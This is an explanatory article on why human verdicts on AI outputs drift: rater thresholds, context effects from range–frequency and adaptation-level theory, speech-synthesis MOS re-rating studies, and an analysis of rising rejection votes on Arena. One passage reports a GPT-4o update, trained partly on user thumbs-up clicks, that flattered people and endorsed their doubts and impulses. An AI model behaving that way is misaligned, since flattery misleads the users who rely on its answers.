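# How Human Judgments of AI Behavior Change with Rater Age, Experience and Earlier Models

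## What a human verdict on an AI system measures

In human evaluation of AI, people judge what a system produces, such as whether an answer is good enough, which of two answers is better, or whether a reply is safe to give. Researchers and companies treat the results as measurements of the system, but a judgment also depends on the person who makes it. Suppose a company runs a chatbot for a year without changing it, and users approve of 80% of its answers in January but only 70% in December. The drop must come from a change in the users, their questions or the way the company collects ratings.

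Real cases are rarely this simple. *Users claim Claude AI is getting dumber, Anthropic says it's not*, an article in The Decoder, describes a Reddit user's complaint that Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, had begun to forget tasks and struggle with basic coding. Many others agreed, but Anthropic replied that it had made no changes. In *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, the software developer Simon Willison remarked that such complaints often turn out to be unfounded, but the one he was writing about was true. A faulty upgrade had lowered the quality of some answers for 56.5 hours.

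Users were also right in the spring of 2026. Fortune (2026) reported a backlash from heavy users who thought Claude was making more mistakes and taking poor shortcuts. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic traced reports of worse answers to three changes in the products around the model. It had lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from a session, and added an instruction to keep answers short, which lowered its score on one test by 3%. The changes did not affect programmers who used the model directly through Anthropic's API. Anthropic also admitted that it could not at first tell the complaints from normal variation in feedback. It had admitted the same about an earlier set of bugs in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025).

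A fall in approval does not by itself show whether the system or its judges changed. To study the judges, researchers need a *frozen model*, a version that does not change, such as a dated snapshot or a published set of weights. Even a frozen model can behave differently if its operator changes the standing instructions or the limit on answer length. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) used frozen models in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* and found that people rejected the models' answers more and more often between 2023 and 2024.

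### Where the verdicts go

The best-known public leaderboard is Arena, previously called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes. According to LMArena, people have cast tens of millions of these votes on more than 400 models. Some of the models are unreleased versions listed under codenames, and Arena's *FAQ* invites voters to influence which of them move forward.

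Developers also train on human verdicts. In reinforcement learning, a developer has the model write answers, scores them, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an update to GPT-4o in which thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT users supplied one of the scores. Before the release, a small group of users tried the update and liked it, while some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off. OpenAI followed the users' verdict and finished the rollout on April 25, 2025. It began withdrawing the update three days later because the model flattered people and endorsed their doubts and impulses.

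Safety work relies on human judges too. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (2026) lists safety evaluation and adversarial testing among the tasks of the company's paid workers, along with choosing between answers. This work differs from a human *baseline*, in which people do the task themselves so that researchers can compare their scores with the model's. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 such baselines in *Position* and found their methods lacking.

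### Absolute and comparative verdicts

An *absolute verdict* judges one output against a standard the rater has in mind, such as "acceptable", "unsafe", 4 out of 5 or a thumbs-down. A *comparative verdict* judges which of two outputs, seen together, is better. Arena collects both kinds through the same four buttons. "A is better" and "B is better" are comparative. "Both are bad" is absolute because the rater needs some idea of what is good enough to choose it. The fourth button, "tie", doesn't show how good the answers are, since a rater can choose it for two superb answers or two mediocre ones.

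Leaderboards usually turn comparative verdicts into a ranking with *Bradley–Terry ratings*. As *Chatbot Arena* (2024) and *DSArena* (2026) explain, the method gives each model a positive strength $s$ and sets the chance that A beats B at $s_A/(s_A+s_B)$. It then finds the strengths that best fit the recorded wins and losses. On the scale Arena borrowed from chess, a lead of 100 points means the stronger model should win about 64% of the time, and a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one.

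That formula uses only the ratio of two strengths. Doubling every strength leaves each prediction unchanged, so the ratings don't show whether any of the models is good enough. "Both are bad" votes do contain that information, but they are hard to fit into the formula. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) leaves them out of its ranking. Chen and colleagues count each one as half a win for both models, and this choice can affect the ratings. Suppose that in 100 votes on one pair, the stronger model wins 60 and loses 20, and voters reject both answers in the other 20. With half-wins, its score is 70%. If voters grow stricter and the split becomes 45, 15 and 40, its score drops to 65%, although it still wins three quarters of the votes that pick a winner. Stricter voters can therefore bring the models' ratings closer together even when their preferences between the models haven't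 changed.

### The threshold model

Chen and colleagues fit both kinds of verdict into one small model. A rater sees two answers, whose qualities as the rater perceives them are $q_a$ and $q_b$. The rater also has an *acceptance threshold* $r$, the quality an output must reach before the rater accepts it. Then:

- if $\max(q_a, q_b) < r$, the rater rejects both answers;
- otherwise, the rater picks the answer with the higher quality.

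Suppose two raters agree that answer A has quality 6 and answer B has quality 7. The rater with a threshold of 5 votes for B, while the rater with a threshold of 8 votes "both are bad". They differ only in the minimum quality they demand. If the website had forced the stricter rater to choose between the two answers, that rater would also have voted for B.

The qualities here are perceived ones, and flattery can raise them. Users who liked the flattering version of GPT-4o were sincerely reporting a high $q$. The same model of judgment applies to safety raters if perceived safety replaces perceived quality, and $r$ is then the level below which the rater calls a reply unsafe.

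A single vote shows only whether an answer fell above or below the rater's threshold, so a drift in standards shows up in the share of pairs rejected. Suppose a rater judges ten pairs whose better answers have qualities from 1 to 10, and rejects a pair when its better answer falls below the threshold. With a threshold of 5 the rater rejects four pairs, and with a threshold of 8 the rater rejects seven. The rejection rate rises from 40% to 70% on the same pairs because the verdict changes for those whose better answers have qualities 5, 6 and 7. A model that always produces answers of quality 9 would show no decline under the stricter rater, and neither would a model so poor that every rater already rejected it. The same shift in standards can therefore look large for one model and be invisible for another, and it would be a mistake to read that as a difference between the models.

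Shifting standards should mostly leave comparative verdicts unaffected, because choosing the better of two visible answers needs no remembered standard. But Chen and colleagues point out that the model does not guarantee this, since a higher threshold also changes which comparisons end in a choice. For example, a stronger AI system might win on 40 of 50 easy prompts and 25 of 50 hard ones, or 65% overall. If the threshold rises until voters reject both answers to every hard prompt, only the easy prompts produce a winner, and the stronger system's share of wins rises to 80%. Whether this happens in practice depends on whether the comparisons that drop out resemble those that stay.

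### How a score can move while the system stands still

In the earlier example, a rater with a threshold of 5 compares answers of quality 6 and 7 and votes for B. Several events can turn that vote into a rejection.

The threshold may rise, say to 8, or it may stay at 5 while the rater looks harder. For example, a rater who starts checking references may discover that both answers invented one, and now see them as a 3 and a 4. Chen and colleagues call the rater "pickier" in either case, and they concede that the vote cannot distinguish the two. Both are changes in the rater, but they should be treated differently. The rater who checks references has arguably become a better judge, and the earlier, higher scores were wrong, whereas a rater who has only come to expect more has learned nothing new about the answer.

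The task may change because the prompts get harder. Given a tougher request, the same two models might produce answers that deserve a 3 and a 4, and an unchanged rater would rightly reject them. Live platforms are constantly exposed to changes in the task. LMArena reports that around 70% of each month's prompts are new. OpenAI gives a similar warning about a safety check of GPT-5.4 Thinking, whose results it ties to one point in time partly because user traffic changes over time. On LMArena, the task and the judge are also hard to separate because the voter writes the prompt. Experience with good models could plausibly raise a voter's threshold and encourage them to ask for more.

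A rater's verdict may also depend on the surrounding examples, so the same rater may mark an average answer lower in a batch of excellent answers than in a batch of poor ones. This shift in the rater's judgment is caused by the make-up of the test, which the test's designer can alter. LMArena's policy is to show new and top-voted models more often and retire models that the public can no longer use, so an old model that remains is compared with increasingly strong ones. This is also a statistical problem, because the Bradley–Terry method assumes an unbiased sample of comparisons, as *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) stresses.

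Finally, different people may do the rating. If half the raters have a threshold of 5 and half a threshold of 8, half of them reject our pair. If the strict raters become four fifths of the pool, the rejection rate rises to 80%, even though no individual rater has changed.

### Four facts about a rater

Four facts about the rater and the rating matter for how verdicts change over time. *Age* is how old the rater is when giving the verdict. *Birth cohort* is the period in which the rater was born. *Date* is when the rating takes place. *Exposure history* is the set of AI systems and outputs the rater has already encountered.

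A rater's age, birth cohort, exposure to AI systems and date of rating are easy to confuse. Two people who rate the same saved answer at age 25, one in 2023 and the other in 2026, differ in birth cohort and date, and probably in exposure. If two people born on the same day rate the answer on the same afternoon, their age, cohort and date all match. But if one has used chatbots daily for three years and the other first tried one last week, their verdicts may still differ, because they have different ideas of what a normal answer is. A change in what people take as normal that leads them or a later group to judge the same thing differently is called a *shifting baseline*, a term from fisheries science.

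For AI, "cohort" can also mean people who first used or rated the technology at about the same time. Chen and colleagues group Arena's voters this way, by the date of their first recorded vote. A seventy-year-old and a student who both arrived in March 2024 belong to the same arrival cohort but different birth cohorts.

Existing data cover these facts poorly. The public Arena log that Chen and colleagues used gives the time of each vote and a scrambled identifier derived from the voter's network address, which identifies a device or network more than a person. It shows which models a voter saw on Arena, but not the voter's age or which models they used elsewhere. The Arena data behind *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* have no voter identifiers, so votes from one frequent user and from fifty occasional visitors can be indistinguishable.

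### Rater drift and composition effects

*Rater drift* is a change over time in how the same rater, or the same pool of raters, judges the same material. A *composition effect* is a change in the average score caused by a different mix of raters, with no rater changing their mind. A pool's average score can change for either reason or both, and the average alone does not show which.

Suppose 60% of a site's raters are newcomers, who accept 80% of a frozen model's answers, and 40% are experienced raters, who accept 50%. The overall acceptance rate is 68%. A year later, newcomers make up only 30% of the pool, both groups judge exactly as before, and the rate is 59%. If instead the mix stays the same but every rater becomes stricter, so that newcomers accept 71% and experienced raters 41%, the rate also falls to 59%. A company watching only the total would see the same nine-point fall in both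 cases. Reweighting the raters to last year's mix would undo the fall in the first case but have no effect in the second, where the mix hasn't changed.

A leaderboard's ranking can also stay the same when its pool of voters changes. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) gives an example with six models, *a* to *f*. In one population, 60% of voters rank the models from *a* down to *f*, which puts *f* last, and the other 40% rank them in reverse, which puts *f* first. In another population, voters hold ten different orders, but every voter puts *f* fourth. Each pair of models gets the same split of votes in both populations, so Bradley–Terry returns the same ranking, with *f* at the bottom. If a leaderboard's voters shifted from one population to the other, its ratings would not change.

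## How the other examples in a test shift a rating

In 1965 the psychologist Allen Parducci used *range–frequency theory* to describe how the surrounding examples shift people's ratings when they sort things into categories such as "bad", "fair" and "good".

Parducci's idea was that people compromise between two habits. They divide the distance between the worst and best items into equal stretches, one for each category, and they also try to use every category about equally often. The compromise is a weighted average:

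$$J = wR + (1 - w)F$$

Here $J$ is the judgment, on a scale from 0 to 1. $R$ is the item's position between the worst and best items present, so an item halfway between them has $R = 0.5$. $F$ is the item's rank, expressed as the share of the other items it beats. The weight $w$ sets how much $R$ counts relative to $F$.

Suppose an item of quality 5 is in a test whose other items have qualities 2, 3, 4 and 7. It lies three fifths of the way from 2 to 7, so $R = 0.6$, and it is better than three of the four others, so $F = 0.75$. With $w = 0.5$, $J$ is 0.675. On a five-point scale, where the rating is $1 + 4J$, the item gets 3.7. If the other items have qualities 4, 7, 8 and 9 instead, it gets 1.9. The table adds two more tests, which share the same worst and best items.

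| Qualities in the test | $R$ for the item of quality 5 | $F$ | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4, 5, 7 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 3.7 |
| 4, 5, 7, 8, 9 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1.9 |
| 1, 2, 3, 5, 9 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 3.5 |
| 1, 5, 7, 8, 9 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 2.5 |

In the last two rows, the rating moves by a full point even though both ends of the range stay fixed. The items in between have changed, which changes the rated item's rank.

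Ratings in the formula do not depend on absolute quality, so adding 2 to the quality of every item in a test leaves every rating the same. A narrow range also magnifies small differences, because a gap of one quality step is a seventh of a range from 2 to 9 but half of a range from 7 to 9.

Parducci's "items present" can mean the items in one session or every item of that kind a person has encountered. Chen and colleagues use the broader meaning when they apply the theory to language models. Most of the evidence concerns the narrower one, because experimenters can control only the items in a session.

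It is also unclear whether the context changes what people perceive or only the label they choose. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* gives some evidence that it changes both. Its two experiments confirmed that people sort colors differently when blue ones become more or less common, by an amount that Parducci's model can predict. When people instead rated how similar colors looked, with no categories to choose from, their answers also shifted with the context.

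### Old voices in new tests

Speech synthesis researchers have kept old clips of artificial voices for years and asked new listeners to rate them. The saved clips stay the same, as a frozen model does. Since 2005, teams in the Blizzard Challenge have built synthetic voices from shared recordings, and the organizers publish the audio and ratings. Listeners usually score each clip from 1 to 5, and the average is the *mean opinion score* (MOS).

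Cooper and Yamagishi (2021), in *How do Voices from Past Speech Synthesis Challenges Compare Today?*, put 187 systems into a single test. The systems came from Blizzard Challenges between 2008 and 2016, three rounds of a similar contest in converting one speaker's voice into another's, and a toolkit called ESPnet. Some of the "systems" were recordings of real people. Each of 304 listeners rated one clip from every system.

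The new scores followed the old ones closely within each contest, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.99 across systems, and the rankings also matched well. However, the absolute scores differed. The typical gap between a system's old and new averages (the root mean squared error) ranged from 0.09 points for the ESPnet systems to 0.77 for the 2018 voice conversion contest.

Cooper and Yamagishi attribute the large gaps to context. The systems' age alone would not explain them, because ratings of the 2008 systems changed by only 0.33 points, less than half as much as ratings of the 2018 systems. The choice of listeners may have contributed, since the new listeners were native Japanese speakers judging English speech, but Cooper and Yamagishi point to an earlier contest in which Japanese and English listeners agreed closely.

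Le Maguer, King and Harte (2022), in *Back to the Future*, made a larger change to the other examples in the test. They took the best example of each older technology from the 2013 Blizzard Challenge and added four modern neural systems. The old systems scored a full point lower than they had originally. They kept their order, as Cooper and Yamagishi (2023) note in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, but the difference between two of them was no longer statistically significant, because the better new systems had pushed the old systems' scores closer together.

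Nine years separated those two tests, so listeners might have rated the old voices lower simply because they had grown used to better ones in daily life. To separate the effect of time from the effect of new systems, researchers need to vary one without the other. Le Maguer, King and Harte then ran four experiments that repeated and extended the 2013 challenge, and published them in 2024 as *The Limits of the Mean Opinion Score for Speech Synthesis Evaluation*. *Innovative Research Sheds Light on Limitations of Popular Evaluation Metric*, a statement from ADAPT, the Irish research center where two of the three worked, reports that the mean opinion score (MOS) responded to the presence of both worse and better systems, so the other systems in a test affect ratings independently of the passage of time.

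In *MOS vs. AB* (2023), Camp, Kenter and colleagues at Google measured how much ratings changed over time when the other clips in a test stayed the same. They repeated listening tests first run during the previous year or so. Each MOS test contained clips from only one system, and the repeat used the same clips, question and scale. Scores differed by 0.015 points on average, with a margin of error of 0.021, so there was no detectable drop. They chose this short period partly because they did not expect progress in the field to lower scores that quickly. The result makes it unlikely that MOS shifts by a full point for no reason, but listeners' expectations could still have changed slowly between 2013 and 2022.

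### Narrowing the field

In their 2023 study, Cooper and Yamagishi deliberately varied which systems were rated together. Starting from the 187 systems in their earlier test, they kept the best 93, then the best 46, 23 and 11, and ran a new listening test at each step. They recruited 200 listeners in all and let each take part only once, so that memories of one test wouldn't affect ratings in another.

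They were looking for *range-equalizing bias*, listeners' tendency to use the whole rating scale however good or bad the clips are. Audio researchers also call this the "rubber ruler" effect, because the scale seems to stretch or shrink to fit the clips. It corresponds to the $R$ in Parducci's formula.

In the original test, the top 11 systems received more than 3,300 ratings, none of them a 1. When listeners heard only those 11, they stretched their ratings down the scale and gave many 1s. The best entry from the 2011 Blizzard Challenge fell the most, by 1.28 points, from 4.12 ("good") to about 2.84 (slightly below "fair"), although its samples were the same. Five of the other ten systems were recordings of human speech. Ratings had little room to rise at the top of the scale, and no system gained more than 0.15 points.

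Some of that 1.28-point fall has other explanations. Cooper and Yamagishi chose the top systems by their scores in the first test, and a system that reached the top partly by luck will tend to score lower when new listeners rate it. They suspect that the first test ranked this system too high. The new listeners were also native English speakers, while the earlier group was Japanese. Comparing two of the new tests largely avoids both problems. The system scored 0.89 points lower than in the first test when it was rated among 23 systems, and another 0.39 lower when it was rated among 11.

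Listeners stretched the scale only partly. When they heard only the top systems, they still chose high scores more often than low ones. Cooper and Yamagishi take this as a sign that listeners keep some sense of absolute quality. The result is evidence against the idea that people use each category equally often. But listeners who only compared the clips with each other could also give mostly high scores if most clips were close to the best one and a few were much worse. Tests that move a known sample up or down give firmer evidence, and they too suggest that listeners adjust only partway.

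Researchers who want to tell the best systems apart have good reason to leave the weak ones out. Among the top 11 systems, the original test found only two statistically significant differences between pairs, while the test with those systems alone found 25. But scores from these narrow tests can't be compared with last year's, and a small difference in quality may look like a big one.

Cooper and Yamagishi suggest that the field may have been narrowing its tests by accident. The original paper on Tacotron 2, a neural speech system, reported a naturalness MOS of 4.53 in 2018. Studies of the same kind of system reported 4.20 in 2020 and 3.01 in 2022. Cooper and Yamagishi warn that these scores can't be compared directly, because the tests differed in their listeners, sentences, training data, configurations and even rating scales. We would expect scores to fall if researchers kept comparing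 Tacotron 2 with better and better systems, but these three scores aren't enough to show that they did.

### Why reference samples only partly help

One remedy is to put the same reference samples into every test, as the standard audio method MUSHRA does. Listeners hear the undamaged original and one or more deliberately degraded versions, known as *anchors*, alongside the output of the systems being tested, and they score everything from 0 to 100. The original should fix the top of the scale and a poor anchor the bottom.

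Zieliński (2015), in *Is a Multi-Slider Interface Layout Responsible for a Stimulus Spacing Bias*, showed that scores in the middle of the scale can still shift when a test includes anchors. He took 20 seconds of jazz-rock and made versions of different quality by filtering out different amounts of the high frequencies. One group of listeners heard 11 versions that were mostly good, and another heard 11 that were mostly poor. Both sets contained the same original, low anchor and middling anchor, the last of which was meant to steady the scale. The two groups agreed about the top and bottom of the scale, but their average scores for the middling anchor differed by 27.3 points out of 100.

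Range–frequency theory comes close to this figure. The middling anchor beat two of the ten other versions in the good set and seven of the ten in the poor set, so its $F$ rises from 0.2 to 0.7. The worst and best versions were the same in both sets, so $R$ does not change. With $w = 0.5$, as in the earlier example, the formula gives a gap of 25 points. This is an after-the-fact check on one sample, and a different weight would give a different gap, but the theory explains why fixing the ends of a scale isn't enough to keep ratings from shifting.

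Zieliński had suspected that the screen layout caused the bias, since a row of sliders might lead listeners to spread their scores evenly. He gave half of the listeners a single slider for rating one version at a time, and the bias was just as large.

The other examples in a test shift ratings even when the scale has verbal labels. In *Exploring stimulus spacing bias in MUSHRA listening tests* (2025), Balyka and Zielinski tested more than 120 listeners on scales with and without words such as "good" and "fair". The mix of good and bad clips distorted the scores more than the labels did. Zielinski's earlier review, *On Some Biases Encountered in Modern Audio Quality Listening Tests (Part 2)* (2016), advised researchers not to assume that a score means the word printed beside it.

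The quality of the anchor also affects ratings. Schinkel-Bielefeld found that when an anchor's quality varies between tests, listeners shift their own scale by up to 60% of the change. If the anchor improves by 10 points, other scores may move by as much as 6. Listeners keep some of their usual standard, but she warns that a 5-point difference between anchors still makes it difficult to compare scores from two tests.

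A newer method limits the influence of other systems by removing them from the test. In *MUSHRA-1S*, Lechler and Balić (2025) had listeners rate one speech system at a time, always alongside the same original and the same anchor. With a well-chosen anchor, the scores were within about half a point, on a 100-point scale, of those from a full MUSHRA test of four systems. Because the original and anchor stay the same, researchers can add a system later without affecting the earlier scores.

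The anchor still affects the result. When Lechler and Balić replaced it with a better one, the scores of the systems under test fell. Stablecodec scored below ESC beside the poor anchor but above it beside the better one. Lechler and Balić suspect that the poor anchor's specific flaws caused this reversal, but they could not fully explain it, since ordinary 1-to-5 ratings without the anchor beside each clip also put Stablecodec below ESC. A fixed reference makes a test more stable as long as it stays the same, but the scores then depend on that reference.

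### What speech researchers now recommend

The main re-rating studies appeared between 2021 and 2024, and speech researchers now treat their central lesson as settled. In October 2025, Cooper, Le Maguer and colleagues told paper reviewers, in *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech*, that MOS values from separate tests cannot be meaningfully compared. They said researchers who want to show that their system beats a rival should include the rival in their own listening test instead of quoting its published score. Cooper and colleagues also noted that many speech tests resembling MUSHRA have no real anchors, so their scores are relative too.

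Cooper, in *Progress and Challenges in DNN-based Objective Quality Assessment of Synthesized Speech* (2025), adds that researchers should not pool ratings from separate MOS tests into one dataset. She also describes MOS as saturated, meaning it no longer separates the best systems well, and says that side-by-side comparisons do better. Saturation is a further sign that listeners do not always adjust the scale to fit the clips in a test. If they did, good systems would not bunch together near the top.

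Experiments by Camp and colleagues support the advice to compare systems directly. When they repeated tests in which listeners heard two systems side by side, the new preferences correlated at 0.975 with the old ones. When they instead calculated the difference between two systems from separate MOS tests, the correlation was 0.835. The separate tests did worst when the systems were close in quality, as the best systems in a field usually are.

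Some researchers want to move further from a single score. Twenty-two specialists argue in *Hot topics in speech synthesis evaluation* (Bailly, André and colleagues, 2025) that the purpose of a voice should determine the test. A voice for live conversation has to respond at the right moment, while an audiobook voice has to stay consistent over many pages. They add that listeners who score isolated sentences can no longer tell the latest synthetic voices from human recordings, although closer comparisons of the same sentences still reveal weaknesses.

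### A test with only current language models

Suppose a company asks people to rate five current language models every December. In the first year, the models' qualities are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 7. By the next year, every developer has improved by two steps, so the qualities are 4, 5, 6, 7 and 9. Parducci's formula gives the same five ratings in both years, so the company would conclude that AI had not improved. The rating for an answer of quality 5, however, would fall from 3.7 to 1.9.

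Real raters would probably not behave so neatly. If they adjusted only partway, as audio listeners do, the company would see some of the improvement but would not know how much was missing. Keeping an old model in the test would help hold the bottom of the range in place, but Zieliński's result shows that scores in the middle would still depend on the mix of examples. Frozen reference items can help measure such a shift, but they don't prevent it.

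Applying the speech results to language models is an inference, and the effect could be larger or smaller there. In speech tests, a human recording can mark the top of the scale. Essays and advice have no such agreed ceiling, so each new best model can stretch the range upward and lower the ratings of the others. Raters who check facts have a standard outside the batch, because an invented reference is wrong whatever the other answers look like. Their ratings of accuracy should therefore shift less than their ratings of style or helpfulness.

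The format of the test also matters. A rater who scores fifty answers in an afternoon can compare each one with the others, as a listener in a MOS test can. An Arena voter sees two answers at a time, and Chen and colleagues found that seeing strong models in one battle did not make voters judge the next more harshly. Arena voters who reject both answers must therefore be using a standard that took longer than one battle to form.

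## How better models raise the standard for unchanged ones

A standard that takes longer than one battle to form needs a theory of how people store their experience. The psychologist Harry Helson worked on one from the 1930s to the 1970s and called it *adaptation-level theory*. He began with a problem in color vision, and Edwards (2018), in *Harry Helson's Adaptation-Level Theory, Happiness Treadmills, and Behavioral Economics*, traces the theory's path from there into behavioral psychology and eventually economics. Helson proposed that people pool everything they have met of a certain kind into one reference point, the *adaptation level*, and judge each new thing by its distance from that point. In the simplest version the reference point is an average:

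$$A = \frac{x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_n}{n}, \qquad J = k(x - A)$$

$x_1$ to $x_n$ are the qualities of the things a person has encountered, $A$ is the adaptation level, $x$ is the quality of the new thing, and $J$ is the judgment. The positive constant $k$ sets how strongly the judgment responds. Parducci's formula uses an item's place in the range and its rank, whereas Helson's uses only the average.

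Suppose someone has read three chatbot answers, rated 4, 5 and 6 for quality. Their adaptation level is the average, 5, so an answer rated 5 seems ordinary. They then read answers rated 7, 8 and 9 from newer chatbots, which raise the average to 6.5. The old answer rated 5 is now 1.5 points below their adaptation level, although it hasn't changed. If the acceptance threshold follows the adaptation level, better models raise it for every model, including those that stay the same.

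The more answers someone has read, the less each new one changes their average. If they have read 200 answers with an average quality of 5, another answer of quality 9 raises the average only to 5.02. The formula also implies that general progress can't make people more satisfied for long, because differences from an average always add up to zero. In 1971 Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell called this a *hedonic treadmill*.

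### Expectations about one product

Research on satisfaction with software usually starts from *expectation-confirmation theory*, which Richard Oliver set out in 1980. In that theory, people compare a product with what they expected of it, and using it corrects their expectations. Ratings of an unchanged chatbot should therefore level off once its users know what it can do. Under adaptation-level theory, however, the ratings should keep falling as long as those users keep using better chatbots.

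People's expectations of a particular AI product affect how they rate it. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) gave each of 162 people one of six models and a web page about it. The page described the model accurately to a third of them, oversold it to another third, for example by presenting GPT-3.5 as GPT-5, and undersold it to the rest. Before using the model, the oversold group rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 and the undersold group at 4.79. Everyone then used their model for three tasks: describing a picture so that an image generator could copy it, drafting a message to a recruiter, and inventing funny acronyms. Afterward, the two groups' ratings were closer but still differed.

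The description had no detectable effect on the quality of the finished work, which depended on the model people actually used. Whether the model had met people's expectations was a good predictor of how their opinion of it changed, with standardized coefficients of 0.47 for usefulness and ease of use and 0.50 for intelligence, but the quality of their work was not. This link is not very surprising, because someone who has just said that a model fell short will probably also rate it lower at the end. The study took one session, so it can't show whether the gap would have closed after a month.

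Other evidence suggests that such expectations fade with use. *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026) reports an experiment in which people believed an AI was helping them control a computer mouse. They expected to do better with it, but their ratings after the task were no different from those in the ordinary condition. *Trapped by Expectations* (2025) found that frequent ChatGPT users were more likely than others to say that a chatbot's answers met or exceeded their expectations. This finding matches what expectation-confirmation theory predicts for people who know a product well, and is evidence against the idea that experience always makes people harder to please. However, the study compared different people, and those who like ChatGPT's answers are more likely to become frequent users.

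Arena hides the models' names until after the vote, so voters can't easily apply expectations about a particular product. Morabito and colleagues argue that Arena data partly measure how well companies manage expectations, but they also recommend hiding a model's identity as a remedy. Hiding the name fails only when voters recognize a model by its style. If voters who can't see the name still judge an unchanged model more harshly over time, their higher standard probably comes from something other than that model's reputation.

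### Comparing each pair with itself

Chen and colleagues looked for this pattern in 1,260,967 Arena votes on pairs of frozen models, cast between May 1, 2023 and August 14, 2024. They excluded 23 model names, such as "gemini-pro", that could refer to a model that changed over time.

Across all votes on the site, the share saying "both are bad" was 19.4% in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024. It ended almost where it began, even though the models had improved so much that one drawn from the last month's battles would be expected to score about 78% against one from the first month's. Harsher voters could have canceled out the improvement. To find out, Chen and colleagues fitted this equation:

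$$\text{BothBad} = \alpha_{\text{pair}} + \beta \times \text{months} + \text{error}$$

BothBad is 1 if the voter rejected both answers and 0 otherwise. The term $\alpha_{\text{pair}}$, a *fixed effect*, gives every pair of models its own baseline, so $\beta$ measures only how verdicts on the same two models change from month to month. Suppose voters reject both answers from one pair 30% of the time in January and 33% in March, when a better pair joins the site with a rejection rate of 10%. If the two pairs get equal numbers of votes in March, the overall rejection rate falls to 21.5%. $\beta$ reflects the three-point rise in the first pair, not the overall fall. The second pair doesn't affect $\beta$ until it has votes from more than one month.

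Chen and colleagues found that the rejection rate for the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, give or take about 0.35. The average rejection rate was 17.1%. The rise was about as steep for the strongest third of pairs as for the middle and weakest thirds, so it wasn't confined to poor models.

Fourteen pairs of models had at least 50 votes both in May–October 2023 and in February–August 2024. The rejection rate rose for all fourteen, including a GPT-4 snapshot against Claude 2.0, two of the strongest models of 2023. Overall, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The later votes came 5.3 months after the earlier ones on average, so the rate rose by about 1.5 percentage points a month.

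The figure of 1.71 describes 2024 better than the whole period, because voters cast 92% of these votes in 2024. Weighted by votes, the median pair spans only 2.1 months, so the long trend comes from linking many short, overlapping ones. Among the few pairs that lasted at least six months, rejections rose by 1.10 points a month. When Chen and colleagues estimated each month separately instead of fitting a straight line, rejections of the same pair were 6.5 points above their starting level in December 2023 and 17.8 points above it in August 2024. That is about 14 points a year, compared with 21 when they extend the monthly slope. Both increases are large, but the lower figure is safer to apply to other settings.

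### A steady ranking, after an unsteady start

The additional rejections replaced votes for a winner, while ties hardly changed. When voters chose a winner in 2024, they chose the stronger model about two thirds of the time, and Chen and colleagues found no trend in that share. Their margin of error allows for a change of up to 1.9 points in either direction over the 7.4 months of data, during which rejections rose by about 14 points. If voters had become careless or had lost the ability to tell the answers apart, the stronger model's share should have fallen toward half.

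In 2023, the stronger model's share fell during the first months to 9.4 points below its May level, and from December onward it stayed between 4.1 and 6.0 points below. Few people voted in those first months, and on a small set of early models, so the drop may not be representative of voters in general. The evidence for a stable ranking alongside a rising threshold therefore comes from the period after November 2023. Because the share pools all the pairs, opposite changes in different pairs could cancel out.

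### The same voters and the newcomers

A site's verdicts could also become harsher because its voters change, with enthusiasts leaving and skeptics arriving. Studies of online reviews usually explain falling ratings this way, because early buyers tend to like a product more than later ones. If this fully explained the trend on Arena, the trend would disappear when each voter was compared only with their own earlier votes.

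Chen and colleagues made that comparison for 24,508 voter identifiers that appeared over at least a month. Within the same identifier, rejections rose by 1.90 points a month. These identifiers were only 6% of the total but supplied 29% of the votes on frozen pairs, so the result describes regular voters. A stricter test compared votes from the same identifier on the same two models, more than a month apart. The rise was 2.30 points a month, but this estimate is based on only 11,642 votes, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.0 to 3.6.

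Practice on Arena may explain part of the rise. In any given month, a vote was 2.56 points more likely to be a rejection if the same identifier had already cast at least ten votes. After Chen and colleagues accounted for the number of earlier votes, the rejection rate within the same identifier still rose by 1.50 points a month.

Later newcomers were also harsher, although they had no recorded practice. In each identifier's first vote, rejections of the same pair rose by 1.25 points for each later month of arrival. A newcomer in August 2024 was 11.6 points more likely to reject both answers than a newcomer in May 2023 would have been. Adaptation-level theory could explain this, since people who first visited Arena in 2024 had probably used better chatbots beforehand. They may also have been different kinds of people, and neither the newcomers' trend nor the regulars' can be attributed to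 a single cause.

### One strong answer and a whole session of them

If meeting better models raises people's standards, voters might judge more harshly just after seeing an excellent one. Arena is a good place to test this because the site chooses which models a voter sees. Chen and colleagues compared votes that followed battles with stronger and weaker models. For every extra 100 rating points held by the better model in the previous battle, the chance of a rejection fell by 0.11 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. When they compared votes within the same identifier, it fell by 0.25 points, so voters were very slightly milder after meeting a strong model.

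This seems to conflict with the speech experiments, in which one good voice's rating fell by more than a point on a five-point scale when the weaker systems were removed from the test. But a listener in a test of eleven excellent systems hears only those systems for the whole session, whereas an Arena voter sees one pair of answers and then usually asks about something else. The earlier answers are therefore a poor basis for judging the new ones, and a voter who has used chatbots for months has much other experience to compare them with.

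Any effect of a single battle is likely to be small. Across months, rejections of the same pair rose by 7.32 percentage points for every 100-point rise in the average Arena model's rating. If voters' reference points explained this whole association, and the latest battle made up a fiftieth of a voter's reference point, meeting a model rated 100 points higher would make a rejection about 0.15 percentage points more likely. The estimate of −0.11 has a margin of error of about 0.18, so it just rules out an effect of that size but not one a third as large. The test is therefore good evidence against a quick jump in standards, but much weaker evidence against a slow build-up.

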